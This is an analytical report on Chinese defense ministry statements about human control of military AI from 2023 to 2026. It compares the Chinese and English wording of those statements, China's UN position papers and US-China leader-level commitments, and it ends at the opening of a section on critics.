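# China's Ministry of National Defense spokespersons on human control and ethics of military AI

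## Who speaks for the Chinese military, and what "human control" can mean

China's Ministry of National Defense (MND) speaks for the country's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), to the public and foreign militaries. Since at least November 2023, its spokespersons have answered questions about military artificial intelligence (AI) with a few principles: AI in war should be "people-centered", weapon systems should stay under human control, and no country should misuse the technology, start an arms race over it or use it to pursue military dominance.

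The answers are part of a wider debate about autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines these in *A humanitarian perspective on military AI* as weapons that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". States discuss them in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) but still disagree about which weapons the term covers. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC jointly urged governments to finish negotiating new rules by 2026.

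The weight of a spokesperson's statement in that argument depends partly on the ministry's position in the Chinese system, which differs from the Pentagon's in the American system.

### Who commands, who speaks and who negotiates

Under the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020), the Central Military Commission (CMC), not the MND, commands all the armed forces, decides military strategy and determines what weapons and equipment they have. The CMC is formally two bodies, one of the Communist Party and one of the state, with the same members except during short handover periods. Xi Jinping chairs it, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *China Primer* (2026). So the CMC and the departments under it would decide whether a PLA drone must wait for an operator's approval before it attacks.

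The defense minister has less power than the title suggests. In Defense One's *Did China just demote its defense ministry?* (2024), Shanshan Mei and Dennis Blasko, two American specialists on the PLA, write that the ministry mainly manages the military's relations with foreign armed forces, the press, other Chinese ministries, and, for conscription, local governments. The minister is outside the chain of command for combat operations. Earlier ministers sat on the CMC, which gave them direct access to Xi. Dong Jun, minister since December 2023, did not get a seat when the party leadership met in 2024, and Mei and Blasko read that as an apparent demotion for the whole ministry.

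The spokespersons also work for the CMC, so they are not necessarily marginal. Chen Xi, the newest of them, is deputy head of the Information Office of the CMC's Office for International Military Cooperation, according to a profile the ministry published when Chen first appeared in June 2026, which Jiang Chenglong reported in *Senior Colonel Chen Xi debuts as national defense spokesman* (2026). The MND has an office of the same name. In *Managing the PLA's Military Diplomacy*, Sbragia and Allen (2022) concluded that the two appear to be a single organization, citing Chinese reports from 2016 that described "one department with two brands".

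The research firm Exovera, in its *Analysis of the PRC's Ministry of National Defense Websites* (2025), guessed instead that the CMC's propaganda department probably ran the Information Office. Chen's profile is better evidence because it comes from the ministry itself. On that evidence, the spokespersons are serving officers on the staff of the CMC, which commands the PLA, but speak publicly under the ministry's name.

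The spokespersons' answers have standing as statements of the military's position. *Media Relations in China's Military*, an article in the journal *Asia Policy*, describes the ministry's Information Office, which dates from 2008, as a vehicle for "centrally approved messages" about the PLA. A spokesperson is therefore unlikely to be improvising on a subject like autonomous weapons. But answers at a press conference are not orders or military regulations, which the Central Military Commission (CMC) issues under separate legal powers.

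Diplomats lead on treaties. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has an arms control department that develops policy and organizes negotiations on international agreements. Shen Jian, the ambassador for disarmament affairs, presented China's position at the United Nations' informal exchanges on military AI in June 2026, as Fudan University recorded in *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). But Sbragia and Allen found that the military's cooperation office also has an arms control section, whose duties include overseeing China's obligations on chemical weapons.

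### The press conferences and their transcripts

Four spokespersons, all senior colonels, matter for the statements on AI. Wu Qian was director general of the Information Office at the time of the *Regular Press Conference of the Ministry of National Defense on November 28* (2024). Zhang Xiaogang was a deputy head of the office by September 2024. Jiang Bin, also a deputy head, first appeared on 15 May 2025, according to Jiang Chenglong's *New Ministry of National Defense spokesman makes debut* (2025). Chen Xi followed on 16 June 2026. They take turns giving the press conferences. In 2026, Jiang Bin gave the one in September, Zhang the one in October and Chen the one in November.

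The ministry has held monthly press conferences since 2011. At first it admitted only reporters from mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan, and foreign media had to fax their questions, according to the South China Morning Post's *PLA lets foreign press attend monthly briefing for first time*. Foreign reporters were first admitted on 31 July 2014. Early in 2025 Wu Qian announced, in a notice titled *国防部新闻发布将增频扩容* ("MND press releases to become more frequent and reach more media"), that the ministry would go from two briefings a month to three, with one long press conference near the end of each month and shorter releases in between.

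The long sessions take place at the CMC's cooperation office and last about an hour and a half. The spokesperson reads any announcements and then takes questions, mostly on Taiwan, Japan, the South China Sea and relations with the United States. A short release may contain only one question and answer. *中国核政策始终保持高度稳定性、连续性和可预见性* (2026), from Chen's first day, contains a question about a foreign report on China's nuclear arsenal, followed by Chen's reply, with the Chinese and English side by side.

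The ministry publishes the Chinese and English transcripts of its long press conferences at different times. The Chinese transcript of the November 2026 session, *2026年11月国防部例行记者会文字实录* (2026), was on the ministry's website within three hours of the session's end. The English *Regular Press Conference of the Ministry of National Defense on October 29* (2026) took fifteen days to appear. It carries a notice that it is "for reference" and that "the Chinese text shall prevail" if the two versions diverge. Many items appear in only one language. Exovera counted 58 new articles on the ministry's Chinese site and 18 on its English site in the first half of December 2024, and found only five on both.

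Nobody seems to have documented how the ministry chooses questions. The ministry has published information on how journalists apply to attend. Its 2025 notice asked news organizations for a stamped letter of application with details of the outlet and the journalist. In the notice, Wu Qian welcomed all kinds of questions, "even tricky ones", but it contains no rule about who gets to ask or whether reporters submit their questions beforehand. The transcripts identify every questioner as "journalist", with no name or employer.

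There are slight hints of preparation. In the September 2026 transcript, *2026年9月国防部例行记者会文字实录* (2026), a journalist asks about an exhibition on the Long March, and Jiang Bin replies that it contains 1,061 objects or sets, 28 percent of which had never been displayed before. Few people would know such figures from memory, so Jiang may have expected the question or had extensive notes on predictable topics. Either way, a question about AI in a given month is weak evidence of what reporters most wanted to know, because it may equally reflect something the ministry wanted to say.

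### The Chinese phrases

Since the Chinese text prevails, the literal sense of the main phrases matters more than their usual English versions.

"People-centered" is 以人为本 (*yi ren wei ben*), literally "take people as the root". As a principle for AI, it means that humans remain responsible for the technology and that the technology serves them. "AI for good" is 智能向善 (*zhineng xiang shan*), "intelligence toward goodness", and in military use China takes it to include peace and respect for the laws of war. Neither phrase describes what an operator must do before a weapon fires. In an article written ahead of a security forum in Beijing, the ICRC called China's emphasis on the two principles encouraging and linked them to its own "human centred approach", which focuses on keeping human control and judgment because the people who conduct a war carry the legal and ethical duties. That is a generous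 reading, since the Chinese phrases don't have to be read that way.

"Human control" is a direct translation of 人类控制 (*renlei kongzhi*). *Renlei* means human beings in general, not specifically an operator or a commander. The spokespersons apply the phrase to weapon systems but do not say when people must exercise control, or how closely.

The phrase most likely to mislead an English reader is 由人主导 (*you ren zhudao*), "led by people", which the ministry translates as "human primacy". The Chinese means that people take the leading role, while the English suggests that humans rank above machines. The phrase describes military AI in general, including planning software, rather than weapons specifically. A staff officer who asks a program for three possible plans and signs one of them has led the process, and arguably so has a commander who sends out a group of drones and lets them find their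 own targets.

A fifth term, 智能化 (*zhinenghua*, "making intelligent"), comes from the PLA's modernization program. It is usually translated as "intelligentization" and means building AI into weapons, command and training. According to the Congressional Research Service, intelligentization reflects Chinese leaders' expectation that AI will transform warfare, and Xi has set 2027 as an interim date for speeding it up. The definition of intelligentization doesn't rule out human control, but whether the two conflict in practice depends on what a person still does once the AI is in the weapon.

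### Where a person can intervene

In a hypothetical mission, a crew sends a radar-hunting drone to search a fixed rectangle of land, 20 kilometers by 30, for two hours. The drone is a small propeller aircraft with an explosive charge in its nose, and it destroys itself when it strikes. It carries a radar receiver, a stored list of signal types that count as hostile, and a camera. When the receiver picks up a signal on the list, the drone can fly to the source and dive into it. The rectangle contains two enemy air defense radars. It also contains a mobile air traffic radar whose signal resembles one on the list, which a civil aviation team drove in after the planners finished their map.

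Control can begin before launch, when a commander picks the rectangular search area, the two-hour period and the list of target signals, checks the map for civilian sites, and decides what the drone should do if it finds nothing. A smaller area or a shorter list can remove much of the danger to civilians. But the commander has chosen only a kind of target, so nobody on the launching side knows which radar the drone will hit or who will be standing next to it. The air traffic radar is not on the map, so the check for civilian sites would miss it.

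A person can also approve each target. The drone finds a signal, circles, and sends an operator the location, the signal type and a picture. It keeps circling unless the operator approves the strike. The operator has a chance to notice a truck with airport markings, but how good a chance depends on the picture and the time available. An operator with ten seconds, a blurred image and a label reading "hostile" will probably approve almost everything. Approval also needs a working radio link, which the enemy will try to jam, and this is a large part of the military case for letting drones strike without approval.

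Supervision with a power to abort can look much the same on the operator's screen, but the drone now attacks unless the operator stops it. It reports that it has found a target and will dive in thirty seconds. If the operator does not step in because they are watching eleven other drones, the drone will destroy the air traffic radar. If the link fails, the drone either breaks off or carries on, depending on a setting that the designers chose long before.

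In a review after the strike, officers retrieve the recorded signal and the last camera frames, establish that the drone hit a civilian radar, correct the list and decide whether anyone should be held responsible for the mistake. They can ground the drone until they understand what went wrong. The review comes too late to help the people in the truck, but it may protect the next crew if the findings reach whoever writes the list.

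Armed forces can combine these steps as they like, and the combination determines what kind of weapon the drone is. If a person only sets the task and reviews the result, the drone fits the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon. If an operator must approve each target, it does not. The supervised version is harder to classify, because the machine selects and attacks targets while a person can only step in to stop it. In one common sense, the term "lethal autonomous weapon system" covers only weapons that can select and attack people without further human action, so a drone that hunts radars might fall outside it even though radars have crews. The ICRC wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly or behave unpredictably, and to restrict the rest. It would presumably want this drone restricted rather than banned, provided its behavior is predictable. China distinguishes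 between "unacceptable" and "acceptable" autonomous weapons, but the phrase 人类控制 alone does not make any such distinction. A spokesperson could apply it to a drone that needs an operator's approval for each target and, without stretching the words very far, to one that nobody contacts again after launch.

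## What the spokespersons said, from 2023 to 2026

Most of what the spokespersons have said about controlling military AI comes from four answers, one by Wu Qian in November 2023 and three by Jiang Bin in March, July and September 2026. All four answered questions that mentioned the United States.

### Wu Qian's answer of November 2023

On 30 November 2023 a journalist brought up media reports that China and the United States might agree to limit the unsupervised military use of AI, and asked Wu Qian for China's position on military AI. Wu did not mention any talks with Washington, and began by citing the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping had recently announced at the Belt and Road Forum, and China's position papers to the United Nations. Wu then called on all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent and responsible in developing and using military AI. Wu added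 that China opposed using an advantage in AI to harm another country's sovereignty or territorial security.

Wu addressed weapons last. In the Ministry of National Defense's Chinese text, Wu said that China was willing to work with other countries, under the principles of "people-centered" and "AI for good", to seek consensus on norms for military AI, prevent misuse of the weapons concerned, and ensure that those weapons stay under human control forever (永远). Wu used three words for misuse: 误用 (using something wrongly or by mistake), 滥用 (abusing or overusing it), and 恶用 (using it with malicious intent).

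In this sentence, Wu described human control as one aim of a future international consensus, not as a rule the PLA already followed. Wu did not indicate anywhere in the answer whether the PLA had such a rule.

English translations of Wu's statement differ. The one on the PLA's news website has "human control" without "forever" and leaves out territorial security. Another, which Guangming Daily's website credited to the ministry, has "absolute human control", as does the China Daily report by Jiang Chenglong (2023), *China's Defense Ministry calls for 'prudent and responsible' approach to AI*. "Absolute" is a poor match for 永远 ("forever"), which describes how long the control lasts, not how strict it is. Someone who read only China Daily could reasonably think Wu had promised the tightest kind of control, with an operator approving every strike, when he had said only that human control should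 never end.

The PLA's news website timestamped its bilingual text 15:32 that afternoon. The ministry's long sessions in July and September 2026 started at 15:00. If Wu's session ran at a similar time, the ministry had probably written the answer before Wu gave it, although an editor could have added the English later.

Over the next two years, the spokespersons took at least one question about China's own use of AI. On 26 June 2025 a journalist asked Zhang Xiaogang about a Reuters article in which an anonymous senior US official alleged that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, was aiding China's military and intelligence operations. Jiang Chenglong's *China refutes report linking AI firm to military use* (2025) quotes Zhang's reply, which it describes as brief: "We object to any slander and smear against the Chinese side."

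### The "Terminator" warning of March 2026

Early in 2026, days before the United States attacked Iran, a dispute broke out between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and hours later Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from doing business with it. Dawn's *China warns US AI military use can create 'Terminator' world* (2026) reports that the Pentagon gave itself six months to switch because Claude was then the only frontier model running on its classified systems.

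On 11 March a journalist asked Jiang Bin about reports that the US Department of War (the Pentagon) had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI, and about the extensive use of AI in US operations against Venezuela and Iran. Jiang warned against militarizing AI without limits, using it to violate other countries' sovereignty, letting it influence decisions about war too much, and giving algorithms power over life and death. Jiang said this would weaken ethical restraints and responsibility in war, and that the technology might escape control. Jiang added that the disaster in the American film *The Terminator*, in which AI-controlled robots fight humanity, "could one day come true".

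Jiang did not name the United States as the offender, though the question made the target clear. Neither Jiang nor the journalist named Anthropic. Jiang's objection to giving algorithms power over life and death partly overlapped with the company's objection to fully autonomous weapons, which are the obvious example of such power. Anthropic also objected to mass surveillance, which Jiang did not raise.

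Jiang's warning is more specific than anything in Wu's answer. Jiang objected only to "excessive" influence on decisions about war, which leaves room for software that advises commanders. The phrase about life and death comes close to naming something a machine should never do, and would seem to rule out a drone that hunts crewed radars with no human contact after launch. It is less clear whether the phrase rules out a drone that attacks unless its operator stops it, because the drone's owner could argue that a person still made the final decision.

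Jiang then said China's position was that military AI should be human-led and that the United Nations should be at the center of governing AI. China opposed using a lead in AI to seek what the ministry's English text calls "absolute military dominance". The Chinese phrase, 绝对军事霸权 ("absolute military hegemony"), is harsher. China's diplomats use a milder phrase, 绝对军事优势 ("absolute military advantage"), in a submission to the United Nations on military AI, *中国根据联大第 79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*. The day before Jiang's warning, the ministry's Zhang Xiaogang, speaking for the military's delegation to the national legislature, had for the first time named intelligentization as a priority for defense spending.

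### From the arms-race answer to the autumn of 2026

On 30 July 2026, shortly after the World AI Conference in China, a journalist asked Jiang Bin about China's own intentions. The journalist said some analysts saw China courting countries of the Global South and building a system of military AI rules under its own leadership. These analysts thought China wanted to confront the United States over AI in defense and use the rules to hold back American research.

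Jiang did not address the point about military rules. According to the official transcript, the Ministry of National Defense's *2026年7月国防部例行记者会文字实录* (2026), he opposed stretching the concept of national security, politicizing and weaponizing AI, and setting off a new AI arms race. The rest of his remarks were mainly about civilian uses. He cited Xi's keynote speech at the conference, said China uses AI widely to improve people's lives, and called it a provider of "international public goods" in AI.

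When Jiang opposed the "weaponization" (武器化) of AI, the word probably meant using AI to pressure other countries, because it came right after "politicizing" in a sentence about overstretched security concerns. Opposing weaponization in the literal sense would go much further than asking for human control of weapons, and would conflict with the PLA's own program of intelligentization. The opposition to an arms race is easier to interpret, although Jiang did not say what would count as one or what China would do to avoid it.

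Speaking on 16 September at the Xiangshan Forum, the security conference that China hosts in Beijing, Defense Minister Dong Jun urged countries to strengthen control over AI, the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported. The Russian news site Infox described his proposal as wider international oversight of how countries develop and use the technology. At the ministry's briefing the day before the forum opened, Jiang Bin had announced official delegations from nearly 100 countries, regions and international organizations, with more than 60 participants at the level of minister or chief of the armed forces.

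In these outlets' reports of Dong's speech, "control" means government supervision of a technology. A country could support that without requiring anyone to approve a strike. Chu (2026) reported in *AI military risks spark concern at China security conference* that panelists at the forum warned AI had dangerously shortened the time governments and militaries have to make decisions. Chu also noted that China and the United States remained divided over how to control AI in military systems, including nuclear weapons.

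Eight days after Dong's speech, a journalist asked Jiang Bin about American media reports that US forces were using AI widely in military operations. The business news site Sina Finance published a summary of Jiang's reply at 16:14, while the press conference was still going on. According to the summary, Jiang said that military AI should be human-led, that weapon systems should always stay under human control, and that they should operate within international rules. The demand about rules was new, but Jiang did not specify whether this meant the existing laws of war, future rules on AI, or both.

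Sina's summary does not criticize the United States or mention anything like the Terminator. Xi was on a state visit to the United States that day, which might explain the milder tone. But the ministry's transcript shows that the visit did not stop Jiang from criticizing American weapons programs. At the same press conference, Jiang accused Washington of intensifying an arms race in space by turning space into a battlefield. Sina's short news flash could also have left out the sharper parts of the AI answer.

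On 6 November Chen Xi answered a question about the GJ-21, a Chinese stealth drone for reconnaissance and strikes that had just made its first takeoff and landing on the warship *Sichuan*. A journalist had asked about media claims that the drone would change the naval balance in the western Pacific. Chen called the flight an important achievement in building new kinds of combat forces. Chen also said that China was modernizing its weapons entirely to protect its sovereignty, security and development interests, and that its defense policy remained defensive. Chen did not mention human control. The journalist had not asked about it, and an uncrewed aircraft can have an operator who makes every decision to fire, so we can infer little about the GJ-21 from the omission. But it suggests that the spokespersons don't always bring up the principle when they discuss a Chinese weapon to which it might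 apply.

A week later Chen described the fourth session of a US-China military working group on crisis communication and prevention, held in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Chen said the two sides had discussed how to avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation, but did not mention AI.

### The wording compared

The four answers share the principle that AI should be people-centered but otherwise differ considerably. The table follows the Chinese texts, except in one row that uses the English version of the March answer because it contains an extra clause. For September, the table relies on Sina's live summary.

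| Answer | "Human-led" | "Human control" of weapons | "Relevant" weapons | Arms race | International rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu Qian, 30 November 2023 | No | Yes, "forever" | Yes | No | Seeks consensus on norms |
| Jiang Bin, 11 March 2026 (Chinese) | Yes | No | No | No | Supports AI governance centered on the UN |
| Jiang Bin, 11 March 2026 (English) | Yes, as "human primacy" | Yes | Yes | No | Supports AI governance centered on the UN |
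| Jiang Bin, 30 July 2026 | No | No | No | Opposes a new one | Supports a "fair and reasonable" system of AI governance |
| Jiang Bin, 24 September 2026 | Yes | Yes, "always" | No | No | Weapons should operate within them |

The ministry released its March answer in Chinese and English together on WeChat, but the two versions differ. In the English version, China believes that human primacy must be upheld and that "all relevant weapon systems must be put under human control". The Chinese text, as Tencent News reposted it, has only the first point, that military AI should be human-led. The omitted requirement to keep weapons under human control is the more demanding one, since "human-led" is a looser phrase.

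International coverage tended to mention human control. The state news agency Xinhua put human control of weapons in the opening sentence of its English report, *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). The regulatory news service MLex used "human control" in the headline of *China urges human control over military AI, warns of loss of control* (2026), but the more literal "human-led" in its summary.

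The ministry has not explained the difference. Someone may have accidentally cut the clause from the Chinese text, or a translator may have worked from a longer draft or added a line that Chinese officials often use. At one of the REAIM summits on responsible military AI, for example, a Chinese diplomat called for "relevant weapon systems" to remain under human control, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

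The gap does not indicate a change of policy. Wu's 2023 answer and the one Jiang gave six months after the March answer both called for human control in the Chinese text. Because the Chinese text prevails, those two answers are better evidence than the March answer that the ministry supports human control of weapons.

The word "relevant" could matter a great deal in a treaty. Wu's "relevant weapon systems" (有关武器系统) most naturally means those that use AI, but Wu did not say so, and a government could later argue that a particular weapon was not relevant. The word is missing from Sina's summary of Jiang's September answer. Without it, Jiang's demand would apply to all weapon systems, including those without AI. That would be a large expansion to make in passing, and an editor writing a two-sentence news flash could easily have dropped the word. "Forever" in 2023 and "always" (始终) in 2026 both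 mean only that control should not lapse.

In November 2023 and March 2026, the second principle was "AI for good" (智能向善). In July, Jiang instead used 向上向善, roughly "for the positive and for good", and attributed it to Xi's speech at the World AI Conference. Xinhua's Chinese report of the same press conference does not directly attribute the phrase to Xi, but presents it as something China believes all countries should follow. Jiang used the phrase again in September.

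The spokespersons have probably just adopted their leader's latest phrase, but the old one, "AI for good", had more military content. In its UN submission, China ties that phrase to reducing harm to civilians, as well as to peace and the laws of war. Jiang gave no such explanation of the new phrase, and both times used it about AI in general.

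## The ministry's case: one standard for all armed forces, agreed at the United Nations

Most of the spokespersons' phrases come from documents that Chinese diplomats wrote for the United Nations and for the CCW talks in Geneva. The documents are longer than the press answers and in places stricter. Their main principles are that people should control AI weapons and be accountable for what the weapons do, and that no country should use AI to dominate others. Their strongest point is that these principles apply to every armed force, including China's.

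### Where the phrases come from

The earliest of these documents is the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), which China submitted to the CCW almost two years before Wu Qian's answer. Wu closely followed the paper, which contains the same appeal to major countries to be prudent and responsible, the principle of "AI for good", and the opposition to using an advantage in AI against another country's sovereignty and territorial security. The paper also complains about stretching the concept of national security, as Jiang Bin did in July 2026, and calls for removing "man-made barriers" in science and technology, presumably a reference to export restrictions.

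China asked for more human control in 2021 than its spokespersons have since. It called for relevant weapon systems to be under human control and for states to make efforts "to ensure human suspension at any time". For a drone that hunts radars, this would mean that someone could still call off the attack after launch. A government that tried and failed to make this possible could still comply, because China asked only for "efforts". China also wanted states to set up accountability mechanisms, train operators, and avoid prematurely using technologies that might have serious consequences.

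The Global AI Governance Initiative covers AI in general. *Artificial Intelligence Issues*, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, dates it to 20 October 2023. When China later summarized the Initiative's military content for the UN, it mentioned only the call for prudence and responsibility, which was already in the 2021 paper. Wu cited the Initiative six weeks after its release, probably more for Xi's authority than for anything new in it.

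In April 2025 China submitted its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025) to the UN under General Assembly resolution 79/239, which invited governments' views on military AI. The document kept human control and human responsibility but left out China's earlier request for a way to suspend a weapon at any time, including mid-mission. It also left out the accountability mechanism and a 2021 proposal to restrict the military use of AI data. China may still support these ideas, since the document refers approvingly to the 2021 paper.

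Shen Jian, the disarmament ambassador, restated the position at the UN on 15 June 2026. According to Fudan University's summary, Shen called military AI an irreversible trend, so China was not asking anyone to give it up. Shen also said that all relevant weapon systems should remain under human control "at all times", about three months before Jiang said "always" in September.

The Chinese text of the 2025 document does not contain the phrase "human-led", and the English text of the 2021 paper does not contain "human primacy". Neither document contains Jiang's objection to giving algorithms power over life and death. The spokespersons have mostly shortened the diplomats' position, but here Jiang added to it.

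### The five points of the 2025 document

China organized its 2025 proposals under five headings. One of them, "agile governance," means that governments should adjust their rules quickly as the technology changes.

| Point | What the spokespersons have repeated | What they have left out |
|---|---|---|
| Prudence and responsibility | Special duties for major countries; opposition to an arms race and to military dominance | Avoiding misunderstanding and miscalculation over AI |
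| People-centered | Human control of weapon systems | Humans as the party finally responsible; respect for human dignity and rights |
| AI for good | The phrase itself and, in September 2026, a demand that weapons operate within international rules | The laws of war by name; reducing collateral casualties |
| Agile governance | Nothing specific | Risk assessment, training and limits on proliferation |
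| Multilateralism | Broad consensus on norms; a central role for the UN | Open platforms where all parties can discuss the subject |

The spokespersons have mostly left out the parts of China's policy that an armed force could act on. One is training, which affects whether an operator notices that a radar shown as "hostile" belongs to an airport. Press answers are short, though, and leaving something out of one does not withdraw it from the policy.

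The rule on responsibility would stop an army from blaming a wrong strike on its software. But China does not say which person should answer for the strike, so the commander, the operator and the designer could each blame the others. Jiang's warning in March 2026 about weakened responsibility in war did not settle this either.

The "international rules" Jiang mentioned in September probably include the existing laws of war, since the document calls for military AI to comply with those laws and with other applicable international law.

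Under agile governance, China proposes testing AI according to its level of risk and regulating it in tiers. A program that schedules truck repairs would presumably need less scrutiny than one that selects targets. China wants each country to write its own laws and ethical guidelines "based on their national conditions", but does not propose that anyone compare the resulting national versions of the single standard.

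Jiang asked for a larger UN role than the diplomats did. In March he wanted the UN at the center of governing AI. The 2025 document supports the UN in "fulfilling its due role", and Fudan's summary of Shen's speech refers to "an appropriate role". A government could accept either wording and still expect the important decisions to be made elsewhere.

The ICRC welcomed "people-centered" and "AI for good" in October 2023, before any of the four press answers. It was responding to China's diplomatic papers in an article for a forum that China was about to host, so the warmth may have been partly courtesy. The article also encouraged China to build support for "clear legal red lines on autonomous weapons", so the ICRC evidently did not think the two principles were enough without binding rules.

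### The argument for restraint by the strongest

China has not set out its whole argument in one place, but the parts form a coherent case. AI could give one country a decisive military lead, which it could use to coerce others, and the others would arm themselves to prevent this. The strongest countries should therefore hold back first, under rules that all states help to write.

The strongest argument that a lead in military AI could be decisive concerns nuclear weapons. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection from Tsinghua University, includes an essay by Qi Haotian on the two countries' military rivalry. Qi writes that AI could help the stronger side find and destroy the other's nuclear forces before they could retaliate. The weaker side might then feel pressure to use its weapons before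 it lost them, even if the stronger side never planned an attack.

Qi presents this as a possibility, not as something either country can do now. He also writes that opaque algorithms and bad data can mislead commanders, and that military AI may not deliver what its supporters promise. A government could therefore wrongly believe it had a decisive lead, which would also be dangerous. The Chinese documents warn against "absolute military advantage" without arguing that AI can provide it.

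The case for expecting an arms race is stronger. Each side sees the other's new deployments as pressure and spends more to catch up, so both could, in Qi's phrase, "win the race but lose security", even if neither intends to coerce the other. Qi applies this to China as well as the United States. He notes that China has repeatedly said it does not want an AI arms race, but he thinks neither country is willing to look weak and both hope to change the balance in their own favor. If he is right, restraint by the leader alone might slow the race but would not end it.

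It seems right that the strongest should go first, because a country that is ahead can give up part of its lead and still defend itself, while a country that stops when it is behind may stay behind. But the leader can't easily tell whether its rivals are using the pause to overtake it. In another of the Tsinghua essays, Sun Chenghao writes that secrecy around strategic weapons, the difficulty of verification and a lack of trust all hinder closer cooperation.

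American officials also draw the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said US laboratories had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A government that thinks its lead keeps it safe will want something in return for giving any of it up, but the 2021 and 2025 documents offer no inspections or matching cuts.

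Their demand is milder than the argument suggests. They address all countries, "especially major countries", which on any reasonable reading includes China, and they don't say that the strongest must act first. They allow "legitimate defense capabilities" and oppose only an "absolute" advantage. A country could comply and still try to stay ahead, provided it described its weapons as defensive. The standard is therefore easier for the United States to accept, but it would not require much change from either the United States or China.

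The last step, having all states help write the rules, can be defended on practical grounds as well as on fairness. AI weapons will spread to countries that did not invent them, and those countries are more likely to respect rules they had a say in. But the framework China wants rests on consensus, which can let a few governments hold up everyone else. The United States, the strongest country, is also unwilling to agree to global rules at present. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

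Sun suggests starting smaller, with a principle that the leaders of China and the United States endorsed in Peru in 2024. The two countries would persuade Britain, France, Russia and other nuclear powers to adopt it, and promote it at the UN.

### The nuclear commitment made in Lima

On 16 November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden met in Lima. According to the White House, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) reported the same commitment and specified that humans, "instead of AI", should have that control.

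This is China's most specific agreement with another power on human control of military AI. Unlike the spokespersons' answers, it applies human control to one particular decision, and both governments published it. It also dealt with a fear the ICRC had ranked among the most worrying a year earlier, that AI might direct decisions about using nuclear weapons.

The commitment covers only that decision, not the software that might detect an incoming attack, estimate its size or rank the possible responses. A leader with a few minutes to choose between options drawn up by a program would still be making the decision, but the program could already have settled most of it. Qi similarly writes that AI is embedded throughout these systems, so the problem is larger than "controlling the button". Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic. He would have the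 two countries divide the process into steps and look for the risks in each, and perhaps extend the principle to other powerful strategic weapons.

The Lima statement is also a political commitment, not a treaty, and neither government's account mentions any way to check compliance.

The White House account contains two other phrases familiar from Chinese documents. The leaders promoted "AI for good for all" and stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". China got its language into an American text, perhaps partly because that language required so little of either side.

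### The talks with the Trump administration

Before Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Amber Wang reported in the South China Morning Post that the two countries faced calls to discuss the safe military use of AI but might struggle to agree. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson later confirmed that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments had held an earlier dialogue in Geneva in May 2024. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, Bessent said the new talks were meant to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors". Neither official's description of the talks included military use.

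At the September summit in Washington, the two governments agreed to hold the dialogue again by November and to set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese announcements, which match closely except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Neither quoted passage mentions weapons. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* lists faster work on military crisis communications as a separate result.

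An accident with a military AI system could conceivably fall under either arrangement. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the AI channel. On 10 October a journalist asked Chen Xi what the two militaries would do after the summit. In the reply that China's Ministry of National Defense published, Chen promised more dialogue and better management of differences, but did not mention AI.

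Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent, giving the American account, told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is short for super intelligence), AsiaOne reported. Bessent also put it more narrowly, saying that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

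If the agreement covers any military decision, a person would have to take part each time a drone selected a target. If it covers only the start of a major operation, a commander could order the operation and leave the individual strikes to machines. Even the broader version would require only that a person be "involved", which is a looser requirement than being in control.

The Chinese account is more general. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". His remark could cover weapons, but Xinhua does not mention them or report any agreement like the one Bessent described. Bessent may have been describing a real understanding that China chose not to publicize, or he may have read a military commitment into Xi's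 remark.

According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither government had explained by 28 November how the understanding would work. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

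## The critics' case: undefined control, unsigned declarations and silence about China's own forces

Neither Bessent nor Xi explained in November what a person has to do before an AI weapon fires. Critics say Chinese policy in general doesn't explain this either. Gerald Mako, a research affiliate at the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, makes this criticism in detail in *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute, a center for the law of war at West Point, the US military academy.

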